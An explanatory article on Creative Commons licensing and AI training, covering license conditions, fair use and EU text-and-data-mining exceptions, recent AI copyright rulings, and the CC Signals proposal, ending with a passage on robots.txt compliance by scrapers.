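# Creative Commons and the use of openly shared work to train AI

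## Creative Commons, its licenses, and when they apply to AI training

Creative Commons is an American nonprofit organization that writes standard copyright licenses anyone can use for free. A copyright owner can attach one of these licenses (a CC license) to a work such as a photograph, article or song, which lets anyone reuse the work under the license's conditions. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and others founded the organization in 2001, on January 15 according to LIMSWiki's *Creative Commons*, and it released its first licenses the following year. Tens of billions of works now carry a CC license, according to Creative Commons' *Sharing Openly, Sharing Globally*.

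The founders were responding to a gap in copyright law. Copyright applies automatically, so a creator who does nothing has "all rights reserved", and the only simple alternative was to give up every right. A CC license offers "some rights reserved", which means the creator gives everyone permission in advance but keeps some rights. Openly licensed and public domain works together make up the commons, the knowledge and creative work that anyone may use.

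Companies that train AI models have used the commons heavily, though nobody outside them knows exactly how heavily. *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* (Luth, 2024) cites a statement by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, that all large language models train on Wikipedia text. Wikipedia is also one of the 22 sources in The Pile, a widely used public training dataset. Creative Commons developed its advice on choosing a license with human reusers in mind. Whether the licenses bind a company that copies millions of works to train a model depends on whether copyright law requires permission for that copying.

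### The six licenses

Creative Commons builds its licenses from four elements. Attribution (BY) requires the reuser to credit the creator. ShareAlike (SA) requires anyone who shares an adapted version of the work to release it under the same license or a compatible one. NonCommercial (NC) limits reuse to purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", a test that depends on the use, not on who the user is. NoDerivatives (ND) lets people share the work only in unadapted form.

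All six Creative Commons licenses require attribution (BY), and three also forbid commercial use (NonCommercial, or NC). Each license either lets people share adaptations freely, lets them share adaptations only under the same or a compatible license (ShareAlike, or SA), or forbids sharing adaptations (NoDerivatives, or ND). ShareAlike and NoDerivatives cannot be combined, because ShareAlike sets terms for sharing adaptations and NoDerivatives forbids sharing them. The six licenses are CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC BY-ND, CC BY-NC, CC BY-NC-SA and CC BY-NC-ND. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA. Creative Commons also offers CC0, a tool creators can use to waive all the rights that the law lets them waive. CC0 places no conditions on using a work, so users do not have to give credit.

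Many commons projects care most about ShareAlike, because it stops a company from improving shared material and then restricting how others can use the result. The condition is enforced through copyright. Someone who adapts a BY-SA text and publishes the result under closed terms infringes the copyright in the original, because the license does not permit that use. If the reuser did nothing that copyright controls, there is no infringement and the condition does not apply.

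### Copyright exceptions

A copyright exception allows a use of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The general exception in the United States is fair use. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, based on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Nobody can be sure that a new kind of use qualifies until courts have ruled.

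EU law instead lists its exceptions one by one. A 2019 directive added two for text and data mining, defined as using software to analyze digital text and data for information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 allows research organizations and cultural heritage institutions to mine for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to mine for any purpose, but rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving the use. Both articles require lawful access to the work. Luth reads the directive's recitals to mean that material freely available online meets that requirement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these opt-outs, even if the providers are based outside Europe, according to ERCIM News.

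Creative Commons tells licensors that they cannot use its licenses to prohibit uses that exceptions to copyright permit. A CC license only grants permission under certain conditions, so its conditions don't bind someone who doesn't need that permission. The organization also thinks there are strong arguments that most training of generative models is fair use in the United States, a position that the next section examines. Following the license doesn't guarantee that a use is legal, because a CC license covers only copyright. A dataset full of personal details, for example, may still break privacy law.

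Article 4 is different because it lets an owner forbid the use. Creative Commons' general rule suggests that putting an NC or ND license on a work does not count as opting out, and that an owner who wants to opt out has to say so separately. Otherwise, a license could do indirectly what Creative Commons tells licensors it cannot do. Luth's position is less clear. He writes that Article 4 allows commercial developers to use CC-licensed works if the creators have not expressly reserved the use, which treats the license and the reservation as separate things. Yet he also writes that the open licenses limit non-research use of most works in the commons. A photographer in Europe who wants to keep a picture out of training data would be unwise to rely on the license alone.

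### The two-step test

In May 2025 Creative Commons published a legal primer on using CC-licensed works as training data. It first covers whether the developer needs copyright permission, and only then which license conditions apply.

Permission can become an issue at two points. One is when the dataset is made, because training usually requires copying the works, and countries differ on when they allow this. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) notes that the law may also treat pirated datasets, or copies made by getting around a paywall, differently from material taken off the open web. This distinction will seldom hurt a developer who uses CC-licensed works, since their owners generally post them for anyone to download.

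The other point is memorization, where a model stores and can reproduce a work's protected expression, not just general facts about it. According to the primer, the only way to detect this now is to find outputs substantially similar to the original, so nobody can say how much a model has memorized without examining its outputs. Not every instance infringes copyright. Developers try to prevent memorization, which lowers the risk without removing it.

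If the developer needs no permission, the analysis stops there. If it does, the conditions apply at different moments.

| Condition | When it applies, if the use needs permission | What following it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | At least a link to the source of the dataset |
| ShareAlike | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | The same CC license on any publicly shared model or output based on the work |
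| NoDerivatives | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | Leaving the work out of the training data |
| NonCommercial | On every use | No commercial gain at any stage, from copying the data to sharing the model |

The right-hand column comes from a part of the primer written for cautious developers. Creative Commons says there that its advice assumes the most restrictive reading of the law and will probably lead to overcompliance. For example, its advice on NoDerivatives (ND) works is stricter than the legal analysis in the middle column, under which a developer could train on an ND photograph in private without breaking the license, because it has shared nothing.

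A bare link may not satisfy the attribution condition. The Pile gives only URLs for its sources, which Luth thinks potentially violates the requirement because proper credit, in his view, includes the creator's name and the license. Crediting the right person is more practical in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which an AI system looks up identifiable documents and uses them to write its answer. The primer recommends that RAG systems link to the particular work, since they can identify it.

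The license conditions may also matter most for RAG, because the system copies passages from known pages and then shows users an answer built from them. On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked a federal judge in New York for leave to file a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the foundation's argument that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. If that is right, reproducing Wikipedia's text in answers would require giving credit and keeping the material under the same open license. As of early November, the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief.

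### One photograph, with and without an exception

Suppose a company downloads a photograph under CC BY-NC-SA, uses it with millions of others to train an image generator, and sells access to the generator.

If an exception covers the training, the company can ignore the license. An exception would apply in the United States if the training is fair use, and in the EU if the company had lawful access to the picture and the photographer had not opted out. The company owes no credit, may charge any price for its model, and need not put the model under any particular license. The same would be true if the photographer had reserved all rights or chosen CC BY.

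If no exception applies, perhaps because the photographer opted out, the company needs permission and has only the license to rely on. NonCommercial applies to every use that needs permission, so the company infringes copyright as soon as it copies the file into its dataset, even if it never releases the model. Crediting the photographer or putting an open license on the model does not change this. The company can negotiate separate terms or leave the photograph out. If the photograph were under CC BY-SA instead, the company could copy it and train on it without meeting any conditions, because Attribution and ShareAlike apply only when it shares something publicly.

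Memorization changes the first of these outcomes. Suppose training was lawful under an exception, but the generator produces a near copy of the photograph when a user describes the scene. Showing that image to a user is a new use, and the exception that covered training does not automatically cover it. If that use needs permission, the license applies, and the company breaches the NonCommercial condition. If the photograph were under BY-SA instead, the company would have to give credit and license the image under the same terms. Whether the model itself, stored on a server, counts as a copy is less clear. Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* lists a German ruling that OpenAI infringed by storing song lyrics in its model and a British ruling that an image model stores no copies.

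A pending lawsuit in California resembles the example. Jamendo, a music platform, worked with a research group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona to offer researchers a free dataset of 55,000 full audio tracks under a Creative Commons license. In June 2026 it sued the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA hit with 8th copyright suit* (2026), Jamendo alleged that NVIDIA went beyond that license by training its models for commercial purposes. Jamendo later dropped the suit and filed a new one on October 12. According to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026), the new suit concerns the audio models Fugatto and Audio Flamingo and adds tracks that Jamendo licenses exclusively.

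Music Business Worldwide's *Nvidia hit with US copyright suit* explains that each artist chose the license for their own tracks, while the dataset's curated metadata came with a noncommercial restriction and a notice that commercial users need Jamendo's written authorization. The answer could therefore differ from track to track. By Jamendo's account, NVIDIA responded to its invoice by saying that the two had never had a contract. That does not defeat a copyright claim, since people can infringe copyright without having a contract. Fair use would be the stronger defense. If the court accepts it, the noncommercial terms would not restrict NVIDIA's use, at least as far as they rest on copyright.

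### Whether ShareAlike reaches a model

ShareAlike applies to adaptations. If a trained model is an adaptation of the works in its training data, a developer that needs permission to train on BY-SA text and releases the model publicly must license the model under BY-SA. Much of the hope that ShareAlike could keep AI open depends on models counting as adaptations.

Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), two scholars at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, doubt that ShareAlike applies to trained models. Their paper, *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, divides the development of a model under EU law into five stages: collecting the data, converting it into usable formats, labeling it, training on it, and producing the finished model. Collecting and converting the data involve copying in the legal sense, and labeling and training probably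 do too, so a license can matter at those stages unless an exception applies. The finished model normally runs separately from the training data and does not appear to retrieve anything from it. If the model contains no protected traces of the works, it does not copy them, and ShareAlike does not apply to it.

They accept that traces may survive in some cases. The EU's highest court has held that a text fragment as short as eleven words may be protected if it reflects the author's own creative choices, and that even a very short sample of a sound recording can be protected. Still, they expect most models to contain no protected part of any given ShareAlike work. A rightsholder would also struggle to prove otherwise without access to the training data. A judge could shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would then find it hardest to show that the model contains no protected part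 of very famous works, which crawlers collect repeatedly.

Luth similarly concludes that training a model on CC material does not necessarily amount to copying or adapting it. He is more willing to treat a model's output as an adaptation. If a user has a model translate a copyrighted text, the translation is a derivative work, and publishing it without credit would probably break the license. Outputs seem a sounder basis for ShareAlike obligations, because a court can compare a translation with its original but cannot do the same with model weights. Treating the model itself as an adaptation would also create a practical problem. An adaptation of a BY-SA work must allow commercial use and an adaptation of a BY-NC-SA work must prohibit it, so a developer that trained one model on both could not lawfully release it under either license.

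Szkalej and Senftleben see two ways forward for the commons. Its members can accept that copyright exceptions take precedence over licenses, in which case ShareAlike will have little effect on AI. Or they can reserve their rights under Article 4 and offer a new license that permits training on condition that the developer shares the model on the same terms. Downstream contracts could extend that duty to whatever users generate with the model.

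Luth objects that it is unclear who could carry out the second plan. Only the owner of the rights can make a reservation under Article 4, and Wikipedia's editors, not the Wikimedia Foundation, own the copyright in what they write. Someone would have to get an enormous number of volunteers, many of them anonymous, to reserve their rights together. Creative Commons has not changed its existing licenses and is instead working on CC Signals, a separate project for AI reuse.

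### The September 2026 licensing guidance

On September 3, 2026, Creative Commons published new guidance on choosing a license, but its advice had hardly changed. In *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, Harris (2026) explains that the organization still encourages people to pick the most flexible license that fits their purpose, while accepting that some situations call for more restrictions.

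The main reason follows from the two-step test. Switching from CC BY to CC BY-NC-ND because of AI has no effect on training wherever an exception covers it, but it does restrict people, who usually need permission. When Creative Commons launched the primer in 2025, it gave the example that a restrictive license can stop a translator whom the author would have welcomed, while the AI developer carries on regardless. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* adds the public-interest argument that teachers, researchers and archivists depend on open material. It concedes that creators who want no AI use at all can be sure of that only by not sharing the work, and that this may be the right choice for some of them.

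This reasoning assumes that exceptions usually cover training. Where they do not, the choice of license matters a great deal. In the photograph example, the NonCommercial condition alone made the company's copying unlawful, and a photographer who had followed the guidance and chosen CC BY would have had no grounds for complaint. Someone who expects courts to rule against AI developers, or who mainly wants to keep a claim in reserve, has a rational reason to choose a restrictive license and accept fewer translations.

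Researchers have been among the unhappiest licensors, since open-access publishing made much of their work easily available to AI companies. Library Learning Space (2025) describes a backlash that has reopened the question of which licenses scholars should use. It summarizes the argument of the literary scholar Martin Paul Eve, who thinks legal protection for academic work is unlikely to arrive. He still sees a strong case for ShareAlike, for reasons that have little to do with AI. He argues that it would stop large corporate publishers from adapting open scholarship into volumes that are not themselves open.

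## The argument that AI training is fair use, and how courts have ruled

### The IBM dataset

In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had collected about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, most of them under CC licenses, into a dataset for training facial recognition. IBM wanted a more varied set of faces because existing systems made more mistakes on women and people with dark skin. It had not asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission. Some objected to the lack of consent, and others objected to helping a technology that police and governments use for surveillance.

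Creative Commons replied that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", to address research ethics or to regulate online surveillance. Its chief executive, Tumadóttir, quotes that reply in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) and stands by it. The copyright in a portrait usually belongs to the photographer, so the person portrayed cannot use it to refuse uses of the picture. A company that bought the photographer's permission could still build a surveillance tool. Privacy law gives the right to refuse to the person in the picture. In 2020 people whose faces were in the dataset sued IBM under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects someone's biometric data.

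The reply was less helpful to the photographers, who did own the copyright. Some felt they had shared their pictures for other people to enjoy and reuse, not to train AI.

### The four-factor argument of February 2023

In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney, whose image generators were trained on billions of pictures from the web. A month later Creative Commons published *Fair Use*, a blog post on one of the artists' claims, that this training infringed copyright. The post is written in the first person ("I believe"), though it adds that the organization had argued the same elsewhere.

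The argument depends on how an image generator learns. Stability AI used LAION, a dataset of more than five billion links to pictures with accompanying text. Training adds random noise to the pictures and teaches a neural network to remove it. According to the author, the model learns what things look like and how words relate to images, but doesn't keep copies of the pictures. The author then considers the four fair use factors in order.

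To judge the purpose of a use, courts ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character instead of replacing it. The fair use argument is that artists made the pictures for people to look at, while the developer uses them only as data. The argument relies on two precedents. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, an appeals court let Google scan whole books to build a searchable database. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, another appeals court let a search engine copy a photographer's pictures and show them as thumbnails, because the thumbnails were used to make the search work and not as art.

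The nature of the work counts somewhat against the developers, because copyright protects creative pictures more strongly than factual material. The author argues that this factor rarely decides a case, and that a model might extract only facts and ideas, which nobody owns.

Training an image generator involves copying entire pictures. Courts accept full copying when the purpose requires it, and in the Google Books case the judges cared more about how much of each book the public could see, which was only snippets. The author argues that image generators likewise don't store or reproduce their training pictures.

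The author has the most trouble with market harm. The post concedes that generated images could compete with the artists' own work. It then narrows the question to whether using pictures as training data harms the market for them, and answers no because the originals "were not in the data market".

Unlike Google's database, which could not write a book, an image generator makes pictures that a customer might buy instead of an artist's. Artists could also enter the data market by selling training rights. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) itself mentions developers who pay copyright owners for data, or give them custom tools or premium services in return.

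### The submission to the Copyright Office

That autumn, Creative Commons made the argument its formal position. The US Copyright Office had asked 34 questions about AI and received more than 10,000 responses by the end of October. In its response, Creative Commons argued that "AI training generally constitutes fair use" under current US law.

Creative Commons drew extra support from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. The foundation had licensed to a magazine a Warhol portrait of Prince based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines, so the Court found that the two uses had much the same purpose and ruled against the foundation. Creative Commons inferred that courts should compare the specific uses, and that training a model is a completely different use from looking at a picture. But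 the comparison can go against a developer if the court considers the product that the training makes possible.

Creative Commons wanted opt-ins and opt-outs to be voluntary rather than required by US copyright law, with standardized ways to express a preference, similar to those for web scraping. One reason was that its consultations that year had found support for such signals but no agreement on their form. It also wanted rules outside copyright to make developers more transparent about their models. It favored the existing test for outputs, under which a generated work infringes if it is substantially similar to a protected one.

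### Two rulings on generative AI in June 2025

*AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) reports that copyright owners had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies by mid-2026, and that fair use was the deciding issue in most of them. By then, the federal district court in San Francisco had tested the 2023 argument on large language models in two rulings issued two days apart.

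In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of print books, and had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. Judge William Alsup held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic destroyed the paper copies and only changed the format. Building a library from pirated books was not fair use, and later using books from it for training did not excuse the piracy.

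Creative Commons' January 2026 brief addresses how a developer gets its copies, which the 2023 post did not. It quotes Alsup's contrast between Google and Anthropic. Google and its partner libraries had secured Google's scans through technical measures and contracts, while Anthropic's library had no internal controls on access.

Alsup's ruling left the claims over the pirated library for trial. Anthropic instead agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Because of the settlement, no appeals court would review his ruling on training in that case. Hollich lists a newer suit against the company, *Carreyrou v. Anthropic*.

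In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models, for which it had also used books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta and agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. He was more lenient than Alsup about the piracy, which he assessed in light of Meta's purpose in downloading the books, but much harder on developers about market harm. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, reasoning that both produce competing works and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria thought the comparison ignored scale, because a model lets one person produce an enormous number of competing works with very little effort.

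Chhabria called this harm market dilution. Large numbers of machine-written romance novels could reduce sales of human-written ones even if none copied a protected sentence. He expected this argument to defeat fair use in many cases, but the thirteen authors who sued had barely developed it and offered no meaningful evidence, so they lost, and his decision bound only them.

The first step of the 2023 argument did well in both cases, but the fourth is in doubt. Market dilution is the competition that the post conceded and then set aside. Both judges did agree with the post that the fees authors might have charged for training don't count as market harm, since counting them would assume that the developer needed a license in the first place.

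For CC-licensed works, the result may depend on what the owner sells. A photographer who gives pictures away under CC BY would struggle to prove lost sales. Jamendo, the music platform that is suing NVIDIA, asks commercial users to get separate authorization, so it can point to an existing market.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on September 29, 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research platform whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence was a startup that built a rival search engine and shut down its platform in 2021, citing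 the cost of the lawsuit.

Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its system. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers rated each passage as a great, good, topical or irrelevant answer. They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The system learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. It then showed users passages from about ten million uncopyrighted opinions and generated no text of its own.

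The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use to a jury, but reversed himself in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). He found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that its use was commercial and not transformative. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, calls the finding that the use was not transformative puzzling, because Bibas also accepted that the search engine's output did not reproduce the headnotes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports Bibas's view that, for market harm, an effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that reasoning four months later.

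The Third Circuit affirmed, finding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them "for a highly similar purpose" to become a direct competitor. *Warhol* describes uses that are unlikely to be fair in nearly the same words, so Ross failed a test from the precedent that Creative Commons had cited in 2023 to support its own position.

This is a problem for the 2023 argument. Ross, too, used protected text only as data, to teach a machine a statistical relationship, and never showed that text to its customers. If using works as data were transformative by itself, Ross should have won on the first factor, the purpose of the use. Markus Brinsa, a consultant, reads the opinion in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) as depending less on the training than on what the trained system was for. A developer therefore cannot count on the first factor when its product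 does the same job as the works it learned from.

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Hollich's slides for a Creative Commons session in November 2026 summarize the case as "Training is not fair use", which is too broad. The Third Circuit stressed that Ross's system was not generative, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and had unusually clear evidence of substitution. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The ruling also came mid-case, on a partial judgment about 2,243 headnotes, and does not bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing most of the large generative AI suits.

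Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* quotes a brief in which even Thomson Reuters accepts that there "may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use", but not where the aim is to create a commercial substitute.

Rightsholders still see the ruling as a warning to generative AI developers, as Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Courts could extend the ruling to chatbots, because Ross lost even though its product gave users only public domain text, and a chatbot that writes news summaries or legal explanations can replace its sources more directly. Developers can answer that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and creates new expression, so its purpose is much further from that of any one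 source. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to face this question almost immediately.

Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, had backed Ross on appeal, warning that Bibas's reasoning "could inhibit countless legitimate activities", according to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also filed a brief supporting Ross, together with library associations, the Internet Archive and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. They argued that any copyright in the headnotes was extremely thin.

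Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court "gets merger wrong" and does fair use a disservice. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would in effect protect the idea. The rule matters for headnotes because Westlaw instructs its editors to generally follow the court's own language, and there are a limited number of ways to state a point of law accurately. On this view, the case should have ended before the question of fair use arose. The objection seems strongest for short factual text like headnotes and would do little to help a developer that trained on novels or photographs.

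### Rulings in other countries

Courts elsewhere have applied different rules, and only some have ruled on training itself. In Germany, the Hamburg Regional Court decided in September 2024 that LAION, as a nonprofit research body, could lawfully copy a photograph to make its dataset. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a music rights society, brought over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI infringed both by storing the lyrics in its model and by reproducing them in answers, which contradicts the claim, common in 2023, that models keep no copies. OpenAI could appeal. The same month, the High Court in London ruled mostly for Stability AI, but Getty Images had already dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any had taken place in Britain. Getty later received permission to appeal on the remaining question of whether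 the finished model was an infringing copy. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court about a chatbot's use of a publisher's articles. Hollich reports the outcome as being that the text and data mining exception allows training but the outputs may infringe. She does not specify whether this was the final judgment or the advisory opinion that precedes it. She also lists *ANI v. OpenAI*, which an Indian news agency filed in the Delhi High Court in 2024, as holding that training is fair dealing, which is narrower than fair use, but does not give the stage of the case.

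### How Creative Commons changed its wording

Creative Commons' January 2026 issue brief does not repeat the 2023 post's conclusion that training is generally fair use. It reports that American courts assess training "on a case-by-case basis" and lists questions that may matter to them. The 2023 post also described fair use as a case-by-case test, but still reached a conclusion. The brief gives neutral background, so the omission does not necessarily mean that Creative Commons had changed its mind. In its May 2025 legal primer, the organization still saw strong arguments for fair use.

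The brief keeps the claim that models extract facts, ideas and patterns that copyright does not protect. It adds questions about how developers acquired and secured their data, and about safeguards against reproducing it. The 2023 post said that image generators do not store or reproduce their training pictures. The brief corrects this by accepting that memorization happens, though it calls it "generally uncommon".

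Tumadóttir writes in her September 2026 essay that copyright exceptions in many jurisdictions "may permit certain AI development and training uses". This is much weaker than the 2023 submission's "generally constitutes", though she is describing many legal systems and the submission dealt only with American law.

The larger change concerns what to do when copyright permits the training. In 2023 the post expressed hope that norms, best practices and dialogue would address creators' concerns, and the submission warned against strict barriers to use. Tumadóttir now asks when norms are enough and "when are enforceable conditions needed", because she fears that people with no way to set conditions will stop sharing openly. She shares the earlier view that copyright is the wrong tool for many of these problems. The essay's conclusion, which Downes (2026) quotes in *A Principled Approach as the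 Sands Shift*, is that new experiments must not come "at the expense of public-interest uses".

Creative Commons still advocates for fair use. In October 2026, a month after the Ross ruling, Tumadóttir and Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge published an article titled *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*.

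## The 2025 CC Signals proposal and the objections to it

### The consultations of 2023 and 2024

Creative Commons began consulting its community about generative AI in February 2023. Its *Update and Next Steps on CC’s AI Community Consultation* (2023) describes talks with artists, publishers, policymakers, lawyers and AI developers. Some of the developers wanted to respect creators' wishes regardless of what the law allowed. Participants repeatedly proposed preference signals, machine-readable statements of how the person sharing content wants machines to use it. Unlike a license condition, a signal may have no legal force.

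Many artists wanted such signals, but they wanted to signal different things. An artist might accept a tool that edits pictures but object to one that imitates a particular person's work for money. Some cared more about whether a researcher or a company had built the system. Creative Commons (2023) reported in August that there was no consensus on how to put signals into practice. It thought signals might persuade people to keep sharing work they would otherwise take offline, but warned that if people used them only to refuse, the result could be "a net loss for the commons".

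That October, Creative Commons and Open Future, a European think tank, held a workshop at the Creative Commons summit in Mexico City. About thirty legal scholars, experts and activists took part, according to Open Future's *Creative Commons Global Summit 2023* (2023). Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023) lists the seven principles they produced. In one, the group called for ways to express preferences about training but treated a right to opt out as the "legislative ceiling". They feared that requiring consent in advance would make much of the commons unavailable, because copyright lasts so long and nobody manages most works. Another principle was that developers should share the benefits they draw from the commons with everyone who contributes to it.

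Sean Flynn, who directs a university program on intellectual property and had advised on the statement, published comments on each point. He wasn't sure that Creative Commons should endorse opt-outs at all, and asked whether the principle would justify new tools to block uses that CC BY allows. He also disputed the idea that leaving the commons open mainly reinforces the power of rich countries. He argued that a programmer in the Global South needs free material more than anyone, because big rightsholders charge global prices with no discount for small budgets. He thought benefit-sharing was a good principle of justice but a new one for Creative Commons, whose earlier tools had nothing like it except ShareAlike. Benefit-sharing became the core of CC Signals, under the name reciprocity.

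In 2024 Creative Commons looked for an option between allowing AI training and refusing it. In July, its *Questions for Consideration on AI & the Commons* criticized the debate for offering only all-or-nothing choices, and proposed finding a way for creators to say "no, unless…". In August, Creative Commons (2024) rejected "blunt" opt-outs in a position paper for an internet standards workshop. It suspected that they would most benefit large rightsholders, who could use an opt-out as a bargaining move, and technology companies rich enough to buy licenses. Later that month it gave examples of possible signals: "Don't train", "Train, but disclose that you trained on my content", and "Train, only if using renewable energy sources". It said that, for the moment, it did not intend signals to be legally enforceable.

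### How the signals would work

Creative Commons presented its draft on June 25, 2025. The draft calls the person or body applying a signal the Declaring Party. This would normally be a steward, an institution or community that maintains a large collection and makes it available. A steward does not have to own the copyright. If a collection has many authors, the steward has to work out with them which signal to use.

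The steward then picks a category of machine use, such as all AI training or only the training of generative models. Creative Commons took these categories from a vocabulary that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, was still drafting. Finally, the steward picks one of four signals.

| Signal | What the developer must do | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Give appropriate credit, at a minimum by citing the dataset | `cc-cr` |
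| Credit + Direct Contribution | Also give money or in-kind support to the steward | `cc-cr-dc` |
| Credit + Ecosystem Contribution | Also give money or in-kind support to the wider ecosystem the developer benefits from | `cc-cr-ec` |
| Credit + Open | Also make the AI system open under a recognized standard | `cc-cr-op` |

Every signal included credit, and a steward could add only one of the other elements. Creative Commons expected an answer to link to the collection when the system could connect the answer to its source, as in retrieval-augmented generation. It set no price for contributions and left the developer to make "a good faith valuation" based on how much it used the material and how much it could afford. Stewards were not to treat contributions as a business model or a reliable way to recover their costs.

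A website would publish the signal in its robots.txt file, where sites ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages, or in the HTTP headers sent with each page. According to Creative Commons' *cc-signals* (2025), the code consists of a category, a `y` or `n` for permission, and the signal as an exception. The line `ai-use=n;exceptions=cc-cr` means no AI use unless the user gives credit. Creative Commons also wrote that the signals "do not aim to limit or restrict" kinds of training, only to encourage something in return. Both descriptions are accurate, but the refusal comes before the exception in the code.

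Creative Commons' *Introducing CC Signals* (2025) called the signals "legally binding in some cases and normative in others". They could bind a developer when the steward owns the copyright or represents the owners, and the law requires permission for the use. In the EU, a court might read the `n` as an opt-out under Article 4. In the United States, a signal would add no legal obligation where training is fair use. Creative Commons had not decided whether the plain-language declaration with each signal would be a legal document or just an explanation.

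Existing licenses pose another problem. Rick Anderson, the university librarian at Brigham Young University, points out in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions about CC Signals* (2026) that anyone who has released a work under CC BY has already given irrevocable permission, so a later preference has no effect. In Radny's *CC Signals*, the German lawyer Fabian Rack notes that the signals are not connected to the licenses. A developer could therefore obtain CC-licensed material under its license instead of crawling the steward's database.

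### A museum chooses Credit + Open

Suppose a museum has put its collection online, with scans of paintings long out of copyright and catalog entries written by its staff. It wants generative models to learn from the collection only if the public can use and study those models. It adds this line to its robots.txt file:

`Content-Usage: train-genai=n;exceptions=cc-cr-op`

A developer that sells access to a closed model can't satisfy the signal by crediting the museum, or by paying it, since the museum did not choose a contribution signal. The developer can open its system, leave the collection out, ask the museum for a separate deal, or ignore the signal and train on the collection anyway. The museum probably has no copyright claim over the scans, but it might have one over the catalog entries if no exception covers the training.

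An open-model developer has to cite the museum's dataset and release a system that meets either the Open Source AI Definition or one of the top two classes of the Model Openness Framework. Publishing the model's weights is not enough, because both standards also require the training code. The developer owes the museum no money and may profit from the model.

The museum's line covers only training, so neither developer would have to do anything for a chatbot that just looks up the museum's pages to answer a question. The museum would need a second line to cover other AI uses.

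### The evidence on whether developers would comply

Creative Commons acknowledged that the signals "will rely on willing participation by AI developers" and gave reasons to expect it. Its first precedent was robots.txt, which crawlers had mostly respected for years even though it has no legal force of its own.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots follow robots.txt files at Duke University. They changed the file on one busy university website every two weeks. The first version had almost no restrictions, the second set a 30-second delay between pages, the third limited most bots to one part of the site, and the fourth banned most bots altogether. Averaged across categories of bot, compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the limit and 26% for the ban.

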